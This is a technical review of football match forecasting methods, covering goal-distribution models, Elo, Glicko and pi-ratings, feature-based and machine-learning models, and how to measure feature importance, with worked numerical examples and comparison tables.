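The bivariate Poisson model adds a shared component to both scores. The home team's goals are X + Z and the away team's are Y + Z, where X, Y and Z are independent Poisson counts. Z cancels from the goal difference, so the result depends only on X and Y. If each team's expected goals stay fixed, raising the mean of Z lowers the means of X and Y, so the goal difference varies less and draws become more likely. Maher found that a correlation of 0.2 between the scores improved his fit. In the example match, that correlation would raise the chance of a draw from 24.9% to 28.2%.

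Later data gave less support to modelling dependence between the two teams' goals. Ley and colleagues found a shared component close to zero, and their bivariate model beat the independent one by only 0.0001 in RPS. According to Hubáček, Koopman and Lit also reported that the dependence had little effect on forecasts of new matches.

Another approach changes the distribution of each team's goals. The Poisson distribution implies that a team's chance of scoring in the next minute doesn't depend on how long ago it last scored. Boshnakov and colleagues instead used a Weibull distribution for the times between a team's goals, with a shape parameter that lets this chance change. A goal becomes more likely as time passes since the last one if the parameter is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the model reduces to the Poisson. They joined the two teams' distributions with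 a copula, a function that can make the scores move together or in opposite directions.

Boshnakov and colleagues fitted the model to four and a half Premier League seasons and measured the fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The AIC fell from 6,650 for independent Poisson goals to 6,628 for the full model. The estimated Weibull shape parameters were 1.05 for home teams and 0.98 for away teams, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05, so neither differs clearly from the Poisson value of 1. The dependence between the teams' goals was slightly negative, whereas Maher's was positive. They reported calibration and betting returns for 1,140 later matches, but not log loss or RPS. In Hubáček's larger comparison, the Weibull and Poisson models scored almost the same.

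Women's leagues may need a quite different model. Michels, Ötting and Karlis (2023), in *Extending the Dixon and Coles model*, studied the top women's divisions of England, Germany, France and Spain. Goalless draws occurred 44% to 74% as often as they would if home and away goals were independent, and the correlation between the two ranged from −0.26 to −0.40. At typical scoring rates, the Dixon–Coles correction can't produce a correlation below about −0.08.

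Most of the negative correlation between the two teams' scores comes from differences in team strength. When a dominant team plays a weak one, one score tends to be high and the other low, which produces a negative correlation across the league even if the teams' goals are independent within each match. In the German data, adding attack and defence parameters and a home term cut the AIC of the independent Poisson model from 8,874 to 7,349. The best of the new distributions that Michels and colleagues proposed reduced it by a further 28. With team strengths included, the Dixon–Coles correction brought no improvement in any of the four leagues.

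### When the score changes the scoring rate

All these models describe the final score and ignore how the match reached it. In practice, a team that goes ahead may defend its lead while its opponent takes more risks. Shelopugin and Sirotkin built a model of this kind, based on earlier work by Dixon and Robinson. The match starts at 0–0, and each goal moves it to a new score with new scoring rates. Each team's rate is its pre-match rate times a multiplier that depends on the goal difference:

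| Goal difference | Leading team | Trailing team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.0% | +20.5% |
| 2 | −4.0% | −7.0% |
| 3 or more | +23.0% | −14.5% |

If the home team in the example leads by one, its rate falls from 1.6 to 1.28 goals per 90 minutes, and the away team's rises from 1.1 to 1.33. This makes equalisers and draws more likely. The pattern reverses when the lead reaches three goals, partly because a team that far behind has often had a player sent off or collapsed in some other way.

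A further adjustment changes both teams' scoring rates at 0–0, 1–0, 0–1 and 1–1. In this example, it lowers both rates by about 15% at 1–0, which roughly cancels the trailing team's increase. The model then rescales the pre-match rates to keep each team's average number of goals the same.

The multipliers are rough estimates. Shelopugin and Sirotkin fitted them to final results, without goal times, and found that different combinations of multipliers gave almost the same forecasts. *Strategic behaviour and risk taking in football* supports only half of the one-goal pattern. When team quality and time played are accounted for, trailing teams score at a higher rate than level teams, but leading teams don't score at a significantly different rate from level teams.

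### How much the shape of the distribution matters

In November 2026, Shelopugin and Sirotkin published a comparison of three ways to convert scoring rates into result probabilities. They isolated the conversion step by using the same machine-learning model's scoring rates for all three. They estimated the methods' extra parameters on 90,979 earlier matches and tested the methods on 311,166 club matches. Their log loss is the average over three yes-or-no forecasts.

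| Method | Log loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | 0.58390 | – |
| Dixon–Coles correction | 0.58364 | 0.00026 |
| Score-dependent model | 0.58357 | 0.00033 |

On almost the same matches, RPS fell from 0.20363 to 0.20357 with the correction and 0.20356 with the score-dependent model.

The gain from the Dixon–Coles correction is probably real. If the correction affected every match as it does in the example, the standard error would be about 0.00003, far smaller than the gain. But reliably detecting a gain of this size would take around 28,000 matches, or more than 70 Premier League seasons, so a few thousand matches are too few to show which distribution is best. The difference between the two corrected methods may be due to chance, and Shelopugin and Sirotkin gave no standard error for it.

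The scoring rates matter far more than the Dixon–Coles correction. By the same measure, a forecast from the long-run frequencies used earlier (45%, 26% and 29%) would have a log loss of about 0.62. The scoring rates reduce this by nearly 0.04, and the correction adds less than 1% to that improvement. This helps explain why such a simple model is still used. In *Analysis of a double Poisson model for predicting football results*, Penn and Donnelly (2022) describe how forecasts from a model with independent Poisson goals won the Royal Statistical Society's prediction competition for Euro 2020, although luck has a large effect on results over a single tournament.

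Errors in the scoring rates also distort forecasts more than the wrong distribution does, so forecasters have much more to gain from better estimates of team strength. If a forecaster overestimates the home team's rate in the example by 10%, the team's forecast chance of winning rises from 49.0% to 52.8%, whereas the Dixon–Coles correction changes it by only 0.7 percentage points. Errors of that size are normal. In the estimates by Boshnakov and colleagues, one standard error in the attack parameter changed the scoring rate by about 8% for Arsenal, who had played in every season of the data, and 37% for Blackburn Rovers, who had played few of the matches.

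## Team ratings: Elo, Glicko and pi-ratings

A forecaster can update two teams' ratings after a match using only the result and their current ratings, whereas a goal model has to be refitted to years of matches whenever new results come in. Elo gives each team a single rating. Glicko adds a measure of how uncertain that rating is, and pi-ratings give each team separate home and away ratings.

### Elo

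The physicist Arpad Elo designed his system for chess. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a defeat as 0. The expected score, E, is the average a team should get on this scale and has nothing to do with goals. For the home team:

- E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D = home rating + home shift − away rating
- New home rating = old home rating + K × (S − E), where S is 1, 0.5 or 0

The away team's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The update constant, K, sets how far one result can move a rating. The home shift is a bonus that applies only during the match, and the 400 is a convention.

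Of the settings Shelopugin and Sirotkin tried on the seasons they used for fitting, a K of 35 and a home shift of 100 worked best. Suppose a home team rated 1500 plays a visitor rated 1600. The shift cancels the gap, so the expected score is 0.5. If the home team wins, it gains 35 × 0.5 = 17.5 points, which takes it to 1517.5 and the visitor to 1582.5. A draw leaves both ratings unchanged. If the home team were rated 1700, its expected score would be 0.76. It would then gain only 8.4 points for a win, and lose 9.1 for a draw and 26.6 for a defeat.

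Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, explain why this rule works. Each update takes a small maximum-likelihood step, moving the ratings in the direction that most increases the probability of the result just seen. This is exactly true only with the logistic curve used above, whereas Elo's own version used the normal distribution. If the ratings are right, the expected change is zero. If a team is overrated, it will on average do worse than its expected score, and its rating will drift back down.

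A higher K corrects a rating faster but makes it noisier, just as discounting old matches faster does in a goal model. In evenly matched games, a K of 35 removes about 5% of a rating's error per match, so the error halves after about 13 matches. But even if a team's strength never changed and its opponents' ratings were exact, luck would make its rating vary around the correct value with a standard deviation of about 47 points. A K of 20 would reduce that to about 35 points, but halving an error would take about 24 matches.

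Basic Elo ignores the margin of victory. Hvattum and Arntzen (2010), in *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football*, also tested a version in which K is k₀(1 + δ)^λ, where δ is the winning margin in goals. With their suggested values, k₀ = 10 and λ = 1, K is 20 after a one-goal win and 50 after a four-goal win. In the even match above, a 1–0 win would earn 10 points and a 4–0 win 25. Holý and Černý describe an alternative that compares the actual margin with the expected one. A strong team that narrowly beats a weak one then loses points, which can't happen when the margin only changes K.

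There is little evidence that scaling updates by goal difference improves a rating's forecasts. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* tested a margin adjustment on 1,140 Premier League matches. RPS improved from 0.20604 to 0.20598, but log loss worsened from 0.9985 to 0.9989. For national teams, Shelopugin and Sirotkin found that scaling by goal difference worked no better than making every update larger. Ley and colleagues had also found earlier that their results-only models did not improve when big wins counted for more.

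### From a rating difference to three probabilities

A match forecast requires separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which an expected score alone does not determine. A team with an expected score of 0.5 could win half its matches and lose the rest, or draw them all.

One solution is to add a draw term. Shelopugin and Sirotkin use a formula from the statistician Roger Davidson, which gives each result a weight and divides it by the sum of all three:

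- Home win: q_H = 10^((home rating + home shift)/400)
- Away win: q_A = 10^(away rating/400)
- Draw: ν√(q_H × q_A)

The draw parameter, ν, controls how common draws are, and their best value was 0.8. In the example, q_H and q_A are equal, so the weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 1. The forecast is 35.7% for a home win, 28.6% for a draw and 35.7% for an away win. Other rating differences give:

| Home rating minus away rating | Home win | Draw | Away win |
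|---|---|---|---|
| −300 | 17.9% | 25.5% | 56.6% |
| −100 | 35.7% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| 0 | 46.2% | 27.7% | 26.0% |
| +100 | 56.6% | 25.5% | 17.9% |
| +300 | 73.9% | 18.7% | 7.4% |

The standard Elo update doesn't quite fit these probabilities. According to *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019), it corresponds to a draw parameter of 2, which would mean equal teams draw half their matches. One workaround is to keep the standard update for the ratings and use a lower draw parameter for the forecasts.

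Hvattum and Arntzen instead used ordered logit regression, which learns the link between ratings and results from past matches. It multiplies the rating difference by a fitted coefficient to get a number z, then compares z with two fitted thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂:

- P(away win) = 1 / (1 + exp(z − θ₁))
- P(away win or draw) = 1 / (1 + exp(z − θ₂))

For example, with a coefficient of 0.005 per rating point and thresholds of −0.895 and 0.201, the forecast for two equally rated teams is 45% for a home win, 26% for a draw and 29% for an away win. The thresholds already include home advantage, so this method needs no home shift. If the home team leads by 100 rating points, z is 0.5 and the forecast becomes 57.4%, 22.7% and 19.9%.

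With a single coefficient, a feature can only push the forecast towards the home team or towards the away team. It can't make both wins more likely at the expense of the draw, as a high expected number of goals should. Multinomial regression avoids this restriction by fitting separate coefficients for a home win and an away win, each relative to a draw. Hubáček used it to convert the ratings from every system in a large comparison into forecasts. But the restriction seems to matter little in practice. Hvattum (2017) showed that ordered models can't make full use of features that carry information about draws, yet found their forecasts about as accurate as those from multinomial regression.

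### Pi-ratings

Constantinou and Fenton (2013) introduced pi-ratings in *Determining the level of ability of football teams by dynamic ratings*. Each team has a home rating and an away rating, and zero represents an average team. The ratings predict a goal difference, and the error in that prediction determines the update:

- Expected goal difference against an average opponent: G(R) = 10^(|R|/3) − 1, with a minus sign in front if the rating R is negative
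- Predicted goal difference = G(home team's home rating) − G(away team's away rating)
- Shrunken error: ψ = 3 × log₁₀(1 + e), where e is the size of the gap between the predicted and actual goal differences
- Change in the home team's home rating = λψ if it did better than predicted, or −λψ if it did worse
- Change in the home team's away rating = γ × the change in its home rating

The away team's away rating changes by λψ in the opposite direction, and its home rating changes by γ times that amount. In *Dolores* (2018), Constantinou found that a λ of 0.054 and a γ of 0.79 worked best on 44,264 matches from leagues around the world. With that γ, 79% of the change in a team's home rating after a home match carries over to its away rating.

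Constantinou works through Leicester City's 2–0 home win over Stoke City in April 2017. Leicester's home rating of 0.463 converts to 0.427 goals and Stoke's away rating of 0.038 converts to 0.029, so the predicted margin was 0.397 goals. The actual margin was 2 goals, so the error was 1.603, which shrinks to 1.246. Multiplying the shrunken error by 0.054 gives a rating change of 0.067.

| Rating | Before | After |
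|---|---|---|
| Leicester, home | 0.463 | 0.530 |
| Leicester, away | 0.209 | 0.262 |
| Stoke, away | 0.038 | −0.029 |
| Stoke, home | 0.538 | 0.485 |

The logarithm keeps big wins from dominating the ratings. An error of one goal becomes 0.90 and an error of four goals becomes 2.10, so the larger error counts only 2.3 times as much. Constantinou and Fenton reduced the weight of large errors because winning matters more to a team than adding to its lead, but they call the exact formula a weakness because they did not derive it from data. A team can also lose rating points after a win, as in their example of a home team that is expected to win by 3.9 goals, wins 4–1, and sees both of its ratings fall.

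To get probabilities, Constantinou grouped past matches from every league in the data into 42 bands by the difference between the home team's home rating and the away team's away rating, then counted the results in each band. Newcastle against Wigan in England and Emelec against Juvenil in Ecuador had similar rating differences, so the model gave the home teams almost the same chance of winning, 70% and 71%. For Leicester against Stoke, it gave 48.6% for a home win, 26.1% for a draw and 25.3% for an away win, while average bookmaker odds implied 47.0%, 27.9% and 25.1%.

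Separate home and away ratings can capture differences in home advantage between clubs, but they double the number of ratings to estimate. Constantinou and Fenton found that ratings starting from zero took about two seasons to settle, and perhaps three for the strongest teams. They concluded from betting returns over 1,900 matches that pi-ratings were considerably better than Elo, whereas Hubáček found almost no difference in RPS between the two over 91,155 matches.

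### Glicko and uncertainty

In Elo and pi-ratings, a result moves a rating equally far whether the team has played 500 matches or five. Mark Glickman's Glicko system adds a rating deviation, φ, the standard deviation of the likely error in the rating. A team with a rating of 1600 and a deviation of 50 probably has a true strength between 1500 and 1700. With q = ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576, the update after one match is:

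- g = 1/√(1 + 3q²φ²/π²), using the opponent's deviation
- E = 1/(1 + 10^(−g × D/400)), where D is the rating difference
- 1/(new φ²) = 1/φ² + q²g²E(1 − E), using the team's own deviation
- Change in rating = q × g × new φ² × (S − E)

The factor g is below 1, so an opponent with an uncertain rating moves the expected score closer to 0.5. The third formula reduces the deviation after every match, and the last one makes larger updates to uncertain ratings. The table shows the effect of a win when the expected score is 0.5 and the opponent's deviation is 50.

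| Deviation before the match | Points gained | Deviation after the match |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 26 | 96 |
| 250 | 118 | 204 |

In this match, an Elo constant of 35 produces the same rating change as a Glicko rating deviation of about 80. Glicko therefore adjusts the ratings of well-established teams more slowly than Elo does, and those of new teams much faster.

Glicko increases a team's deviation as time passes, because if deviations only shrank, ratings would eventually stop responding to real changes in strength. In their modified Glicko model, Shelopugin and Sirotkin replace the deviation φ with √(φ² + 14²) every three months if φ is below 120. They also let the probability of a draw depend on the expected number of goals. Glicko-2, a later version of the system, gives each team its own volatility, so some ratings change more readily than others. Adding volatility barely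 affected Shelopugin and Sirotkin's results.

### New seasons, promotion and relegation

Teams can change a lot over the summer, but pi-ratings, as Constantinou notes, treat a match from last season exactly like one from last week. Shelopugin and Sirotkin add 16 points to the deviation of first-division clubs between seasons and 34 points in second divisions, where squads change more. Together with the quarterly increase, this raises a deviation from 50 to about 68 in a first division and 86 in a second. The first result of the new season then moves a club's rating about 1.8 times as far as it would have before the break in a first division, and about 2.8 times as far in a second.

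Promoted clubs are harder to rate because their recent results came against weaker opponents. Constantinou keeps separate ratings for each league and starts a newcomer at zero, the rating of an average team in that division. This is too generous if the newcomer is weaker than most. A club that has played in the division before gets its old rating back, however out of date.

The modified Glicko model puts both divisions on one scale, so a promoted club keeps its rating, and it also receives a bonus averaging 38 points. Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimate this bonus for each country and attribute it to the larger budgets that usually follow promotion. A relegated club loses the same amount. Clubs arriving from the third division, which the data do not cover, start 90 points above the average rating of the clubs that left. This is because departing clubs have often had bad luck or a temporary collapse,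 so their ratings are below the usual level of clubs at the bottom.

Making the gains and losses equal prevents inflation. An earlier version of the model estimated them separately for each league, and in some leagues promoted clubs gained more points than relegated clubs lost. The surplus accumulated over 25 seasons until the model overrated these leagues' clubs in international matches. FIFA's ranking of national teams, which has used an Elo-type formula since 2018, has a similar problem with penalty shoot-outs. The winner gets 0.75 and the loser 0.5, so the two teams together receive 1.25 instead of 1.

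Shelopugin and Sirotkin removed these components one at a time and measured how much the forecasts got worse. Their test seasons contained 301,671 domestic and 9,481 international club matches. They again averaged log loss over three yes-or-no forecasts, and a positive number means the component helped.

| Component removed | Increase in log loss, domestic | Increase in log loss, international |
|---|---|---|
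| Extra uncertainty between seasons | 0.0014 | −0.0008 |
| 90-point offset for newcomers | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Rating change on promotion or relegation | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Starting clubs at their league's level | 0.0005 | 0.0443 |

The summer increase in uncertainty is the most useful of these for domestic forecasts. The promotion and relegation rules barely matter on average, partly because clubs in their first season after moving between the two divisions make up only about a tenth of team appearances. The rules exist mainly to keep the levels of the leagues stable.

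In domestic matches since 2010, promoted clubs performed exactly as the model forecast in their first season, and newcomers did slightly better. Relegated clubs averaged 0.021 less per match than their expected score, a gap of about ten standard errors. Over a 46-match season, this adds up to roughly one fewer win. Many of these matches also helped to set the model's parameters, so this check is easier to pass than a true out-of-sample test.

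### Comparing teams from different leagues

If every club starts at 1500 and gains only the points its opponents lose, a league whose clubs never play teams from other leagues will keep an average of 1500, however weak it is. International matches can correct this, but they make up less than 3% of the matches in Shelopugin and Sirotkin's data. A dominant club in a weak league can therefore have a higher Elo rating than a much better club in a strong one.

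The modified Glicko model gives each league its own starting level, estimated mainly from international matches. Continental club matches count four times as much as domestic matches in the fitting, and Club World Cup matches ten times as much, so that domestic matches don't outweigh them. After the 2025–26 season, the weighted average rating of a league's eight best clubs was 2441 in England's top division, 2183 in Portugal's, 2057 in England's second division and 2007 in Denmark's top division.

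Starting clubs at their league's level adds little to domestic forecasts because both teams usually have the same starting level, which cancels out. Removing it raises domestic log loss by only 0.0005 but international log loss by 0.044, slightly more than the gain from scoring rates over long-run frequencies in the earlier comparison of goal models. The league levels account for practically all of the model's advantage over Elo in international matches, which was 0.043 (95% interval 0.039 to 0.047). Re-estimating the model's shared parameters without the league levels hardly changed the result.

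The estimated levels also held up well in later matches. For each of 142 leagues, Shelopugin and Sirotkin compared the clubs' actual and expected scores in international matches. The average gap was 0.042, and chance alone would produce about 0.040. Some leagues had clearly larger gaps. Japanese clubs beat their expected score by 0.111 per match over 181 matches, about three standard errors, which the researchers could not explain. Ukrainian clubs fell short by 0.082 after many players left the country in 2022. Russian clubs have played almost no international matches since that year, so there are too few results to judge their league's current strength.

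### What a rating leaves out

A single rating per team, like the goal model with one strength per team, can't distinguish a match between two cautious teams from one between two attacking teams, which is less likely to end in a draw. The modified Glicko model therefore takes the expected total number of goals from a separate model and reduces the weight on a draw by about 39% for each additional expected goal. Removing this adjustment raises log loss by about 0.002 in both domestic and international matches, a larger effect than any of the season or promotion rules had.

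Team ratings also don't account for who is playing. If a club's best striker is injured, the club's rating stays the same until its results get worse. *Predicting match outcomes in association football using team ratings and player ratings* therefore compares the difference in Elo ratings with the average difference in individual ratings between the two starting line-ups.

A result may also be a poor guide to how the teams played. A team can win 1–0 after its opponent had most of the chances, and Elo will raise its rating as much as if it had dominated. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* uses match statistics to make the update larger when the winner dominated and smaller when it did not. This lowered RPS from 0.20604 to 0.20558 on the same 1,140 matches, the best result for any single addition to the basic model. Without a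 standard error, it is hard to say how much of the gain is real.

Combining ratings with other forecasts gives the clearest sign that ratings leave out useful information. When Shelopugin and Sirotkin averaged their Glicko probabilities with those of a model based on recent goals, log loss fell by 0.0034 (95% interval 0.0031 to 0.0036).

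## Models that learn from a list of team features

Besides a rating, a forecaster may know each team's points, rest time and record last season. The simplest way to combine these features is a weighted sum. Boosted trees, nearest neighbours and neural networks are more flexible because they let the effect of one feature depend on the values of the others.

### From a weighted sum to three probabilities

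An ordered probit model works like the ordered logit model that Hvattum and Arntzen used with Elo ratings, except that luck follows a normal distribution instead of a logistic one. Both models take the weighted sum of the features as the home team's expected superiority, add luck and compare the total with two thresholds.

The Bradley–Terry model (1952) estimates a separate strength, λ, for each team. If draws are ignored, team i beats team j with probability e^λᵢ / (e^λᵢ + e^λⱼ), which is Elo's formula on a different scale. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) extends models of this type to use features, such as whether a team has just won promotion. In the simplest version, a team's strength is a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights for all teams.

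Suppose playing at home adds 0.40 to a team's strength, each goal of goal difference adds 0.02 and each point won last season adds 0.01. The home team has a goal difference 20 better than its opponent's and won 15 more points last season. Its advantage in strength is 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.95. With Davidson's formula for draws and a draw parameter of 0.8, the forecast is 53% for a home win, 26% for a draw and 21% for an away win.

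This model's forecast depends only on differences between the teams. If both teams have had three days of rest, rest doesn't affect the forecast, and neither does anything else they share, such as the time of year.

### Sixteen features in 52 leagues

Tsokos and colleagues compared several such models on data from the 2017 forecasting contest. They prepared 16 features, and the table shows which ones they used in their main Bradley–Terry models, their contest entry and a separate model of goals.

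| Feature | Definition | Bradley–Terry | Contest entry | Goal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Whether the team is at home | yes | yes | yes |
| Newly promoted | Whether it won promotion for this season | | yes | yes |
| Rest time | Days since its previous match | | yes | |
| Form | Points from its last three matches this season, divided by nine | | yes | yes |
| Matches played | Number this season | as a modifier | as a modifier | |
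| Points | Total this season | yes | yes | yes |
| Goal difference | Total this season | yes | yes | |
| Goals scored per match | Average this season | | | |
| Goals conceded per match | Average this season | | | |
| Points per match | Average this season | | | |
| Previous-season points | Total last season | | yes | |
| Previous-season goal difference | Total last season | yes | | |
| Team ranking | Calculated from earlier results between pairs of teams | yes | | |
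| Season | Label for the season | | | |
| Season window | Months in which the league plays | | | yes |
| Quarter | Quarter of the calendar year | | | yes |

The ranking comes from a least-squares method, which finds the team scores that best fit which team came out ahead in each pair's meetings over the current season and the previous three. Tsokos and colleagues used their judgement to fill in last season's record for clubs that had changed division, giving promoted clubs 15 points and a goal difference of −35, and relegated clubs 65 points and a goal difference of +35.

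The "constant strengths" model uses home advantage as its only feature and estimates one strength per team from the past year's matches. The linear model uses the weighted sum described above. In the time-varying model, the weights on season totals change steadily with the number of matches played, because ten points after four matches indicate a stronger team than ten points after thirty. The smooth model replaces the weights with flexible curves. The goal model combines a few features with attack and defence parameters for each team, which can change from season to season.

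The table gives each model's scores over 17 test weeks, with standard errors for RPS in brackets. Where a model had two versions, it shows the one with Davidson's draw formula. The ordered versions differed by at most 0.0002 in RPS.

| Model | RPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 0.2242 (0.0024) | 44.7% |
| Team ranking as the only team feature | 0.2137 (0.0025) | 46.8% |
| Constant strengths | 0.2112 (0.0028) | 48.3% |
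| Linear | 0.2088 (0.0026) | 48.5% |
| Time-varying | 0.2081 (0.0026) | 49.0% |
| Smooth | 0.2079 (0.0026) | 48.4% |
| Goal model | 0.2073 (0.0025) | 48.3% |

The constant-strengths model achieves about three-quarters of the best model's improvement over the baseline, even though it uses no information on form, points or last season. Adding features lowers RPS by another 0.0024. Part of that gain may come from the larger sample, because the linear model learned its weights from up to 20,000 recent matches pooled across all leagues. The differences among the last four models are too small to rank them. Tsokos and colleagues also chose the features by trying different combinations, which tends to make the scores look better than they should.

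Form, rest time and promotion contributed almost nothing. In the contest entry, the coefficient on form was 0.041, so winning the last three matches rather than losing them raised a team's forecast chance of winning by about one percentage point. The coefficient on rest time was −0.0001 per day, which is effectively zero. Only goal difference and previous-season points had coefficients clearly different from zero once the model included the other features. The time-varying model with the same treatment of draws left out form, rest time and promotion, and its RPS was 0.2083, against 0.2085 for the contest entry.

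The coefficient on promotion was slightly positive (0.039), although promoted clubs are usually weaker than their new opponents. It was probably positive because the 15 points assigned to these clubs for the previous season had already lowered their estimated strength, so it doesn't show that promotion helps a team.

### Match importance, distance and cups

Asimakopoulos and Goddard (2004), in *Forecasting football results and the efficiency of fixed-odds betting*, fitted an ordered probit model to ten years of English league matches. They found that three features other than the teams' records contributed to its performance: the importance of the match, the distance between the teams' towns and the teams' involvement in cup competitions.

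*Forecasting football match results* (Heino and Sillanpää, 2013) reports that the model had more than 30 statistically significant variables, most of them taken from past results. Win ratios from the current season contributed most, followed by those from the previous season and the one before, while older seasons added nothing. Separate variables for each team's latest home and away results contributed less than the longer-term ratios, and results more than two months old rarely helped.

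Asimakopoulos and Goddard counted a match as important for a team if the team could still win the title, be promoted or be relegated, assuming its rivals averaged one point from each remaining match. A club six points behind the leader with four matches left could earn 12 points while the leader earned four, enough to overtake it, so the match would count as important. With two matches left, the club could close the gap by only four points, so the match would not count. When a match was important for only one of the teams, that team tended to do better than its record suggested.

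Home advantage grew with the logarithm of the distance the visiting team travelled, so an extra 50 kilometres mattered more on a short journey than on a long one. Clubs still in the FA Cup, England's main knockout competition, tended to do better in the league than the other variables implied. Success in the cup may raise morale, but it may also just show that a team is better than its league record.

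With so many variables, some can look useful by chance. Better forecasts of later matches are stronger evidence that a variable is useful than a significant coefficient in the matches used to fit the model. Asimakopoulos and Goddard tested their model against bookmaker odds on later seasons, but only with all the variables together.

### How boosted trees make a forecast

A decision tree sorts matches into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects some of the error that remains after the earlier ones. Suppose a match has these features:

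| | Home team | Away team |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1620 | 1540 |
| Points per match | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Rest time, days | 7 | 3 |
| Newly promoted | no | yes |

*Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) gives typical settings for such a model. The model starts with a raw score of zero for each of the three results, so each has a probability of one third. It then adds one tree per result in each of 400 rounds. Each tree is at most four splits deep, so it sorts matches into at most 16 groups.

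In the first round, a tree might split past matches by whether the home team's rating is at least 50 points higher than the away team's, and then by whether the away team is newly promoted. The example match meets both conditions. Suppose that 60% of the past matches meeting both were home wins, 22% were draws and 18% were away wins. The initial home-win probability of 33.3% was therefore 26.7 percentage points too low for this group.

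In a common version of the method, the tree's correction is this error divided by p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, which gives 0.267 / 0.222 = 1.2. The model adds only 5% of the correction, or 0.06, to the home-win score, to limit each tree's influence. If the trees for draws and away wins group the same matches together, the draw score falls to −0.026 and the away-win score to −0.035.

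To get probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each raw score and divides it by the sum of the three exponentials. After one round, the home-win probability has risen only from 33.3% to 35.4%. The next trees fit the remaining errors, perhaps using points or rest time. If the scores end at 0.75, −0.15 and −0.50, the model forecasts a 59% chance of a home win, 24% of a draw and 17% of an away win.

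A tree applies its tests in sequence, so it can learn that rest time matters only when one team has had fewer than four days. A linear model can do this only if someone thinks to add a feature for it. But trees also fit chance patterns easily, and with these settings the model can store up to 19,200 corrections. Shelopugin and Sirotkin therefore set aside a tenth of their training matches and used them to decide when to stop adding trees.

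### Nearest neighbours and neural networks

A k-nearest-neighbour model finds the k past matches whose features are most similar to those of the coming match and uses the share of each result among them as its forecast. If k is 100 and those matches produced 52 home wins, 25 draws and 23 away wins, the forecast is 52%, 25% and 23%. With only 100 matches, the home-win probability has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A larger k makes the forecast more stable but includes less similar matches.

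The forecaster has to put the features on comparable scales. Otherwise a three-day difference in rest would count as much as a difference of three points per match, the gap between a team that wins every game and one that loses every game. Adding features also makes similar past matches harder to find. With 100,000 past matches and one evenly spread feature, the nearest 100 matches cover only 0.1% of its range. With ten such features, all independent, they cover about half the range of each. The method therefore suits a short list of strong features. Constantinou's pi-rating forecasts are similar but use a single feature, counting past results in bands of rating difference.

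A small neural network has a layer of hidden units, each of which calculates a weighted sum of the features and applies a nonlinear function to it. The network then combines the units' outputs into three probabilities. Without the hidden layer, it would be a multinomial regression. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the log loss on past matches. With eight features and ten hidden units, there are 123 weights and constants to estimate.

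*Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* (2025) describes an early network with eight simple features, such as shots. It also cites Hucaljuk and Rakipović, who added features chosen by experts and found that these might not improve the forecasts. Recurrent networks process a team's past matches in order and learn a summary of them, which functions much like a rating.

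### Why ratings are strong features

Ratings combine many past results into one number, adjust for opponents' quality and give recent matches more weight. Raw averages usually do none of this well. Over five games, luck alone gives an average team's points per match a standard deviation of about 0.6. That is nearly as large as the gap of about 0.75 points per match between the dominant team and an average one in the earlier 38-match example.

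Shelopugin and Sirotkin compared the two kinds of information on 311,152 club matches. Their boosted trees predicted each team's goals from the 52 features mentioned earlier, none of which was a rating. Most of these features summarised recent goals, and the others included rest time and attendance restrictions.

| Method | RPS |
|---|---|
| Elo | 0.2072 |
| Boosted trees, independent Poisson goals | 0.2036 |
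| Modified Glicko ratings | 0.2035 |
| Average of Glicko and boosted trees with score-dependent goals | 0.2017 |

The Glicko ratings did as well as the 52 features. The difference in log loss was 0.0002 in favour of Glicko (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0007). The comparison slightly favours Glicko, because its model takes the expected total of goals from the trees. The trees clearly beat plain Elo, so a large set of raw statistics can predict results better than a simple rating. As noted earlier, averaging the two approaches works better than using either alone.

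How much raw statistics improve a forecast depends on the team rating already in the model, and they may add nothing to a good one. In the study by Tsokos and colleagues, adding points and goal differences to a model that used only the team ranking lowered RPS from 0.2137 to 0.2088. That is a large gain by the standards of this field, but the ranking was crude. It gave a result from three seasons ago the same weight as one from last week, so the current league table could easily improve on it.

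### Measuring which features matter

The easiest measure of a feature's importance in a linear model is its coefficient, multiplied by the feature's standard deviation so that the units don't matter. Permutation importance works for any model. The researcher shuffles one feature's values among the test matches and records how much worse the forecasts become. In ablation, the researcher removes the feature altogether and preferably refits the model without it. SHAP splits each forecast into contributions from the features.

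These measures become unreliable when features overlap, as most team features do. If two features are almost identical, a linear model can put all the weight on one, all on the other or half on each, and its forecasts barely change. Permutation importance can also understate how much overlapping features matter. In a linear model with squared error, it is proportional to the square of the weight, so if the weight is split equally between two copies of a feature, each appears a quarter as important as the feature would if it were included once. Shuffling also creates unrealistic teams, such as one with 80 points and a goal difference of −30.

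Heino and Sillanpää forecast Premier League matches with ordinary Elo ratings and with a version that rates each team separately at home and away. Used alone, the two versions performed about equally over 2,364 matches, with an RPS of 0.1936 for ordinary Elo and 0.1950 for the separate ratings (p = 0.12). In a model with both, the coefficient was 3.16 for ordinary Elo and 1.21 for the separate ratings, so a ranking by coefficient would make ordinary Elo look almost three times as important. When ordinary Elo was removed from the model, the coefficient on the separate ratings rose to 4.29 and its standard error fell by more than half.

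In an ablation test, refitting the model after removing a feature can change how important that feature appears, because the rest of the model can compensate for its absence. When Shelopugin and Sirotkin removed the expected number of goals from their model for national teams, log loss rose by 0.004 with the other parameters fixed, but by only 0.0004 when they refitted those parameters. Refitting made little difference in their club model, where removing home advantage, the most important component they tested, raised log loss by 0.0097 without refitting and 0.0096 with it.

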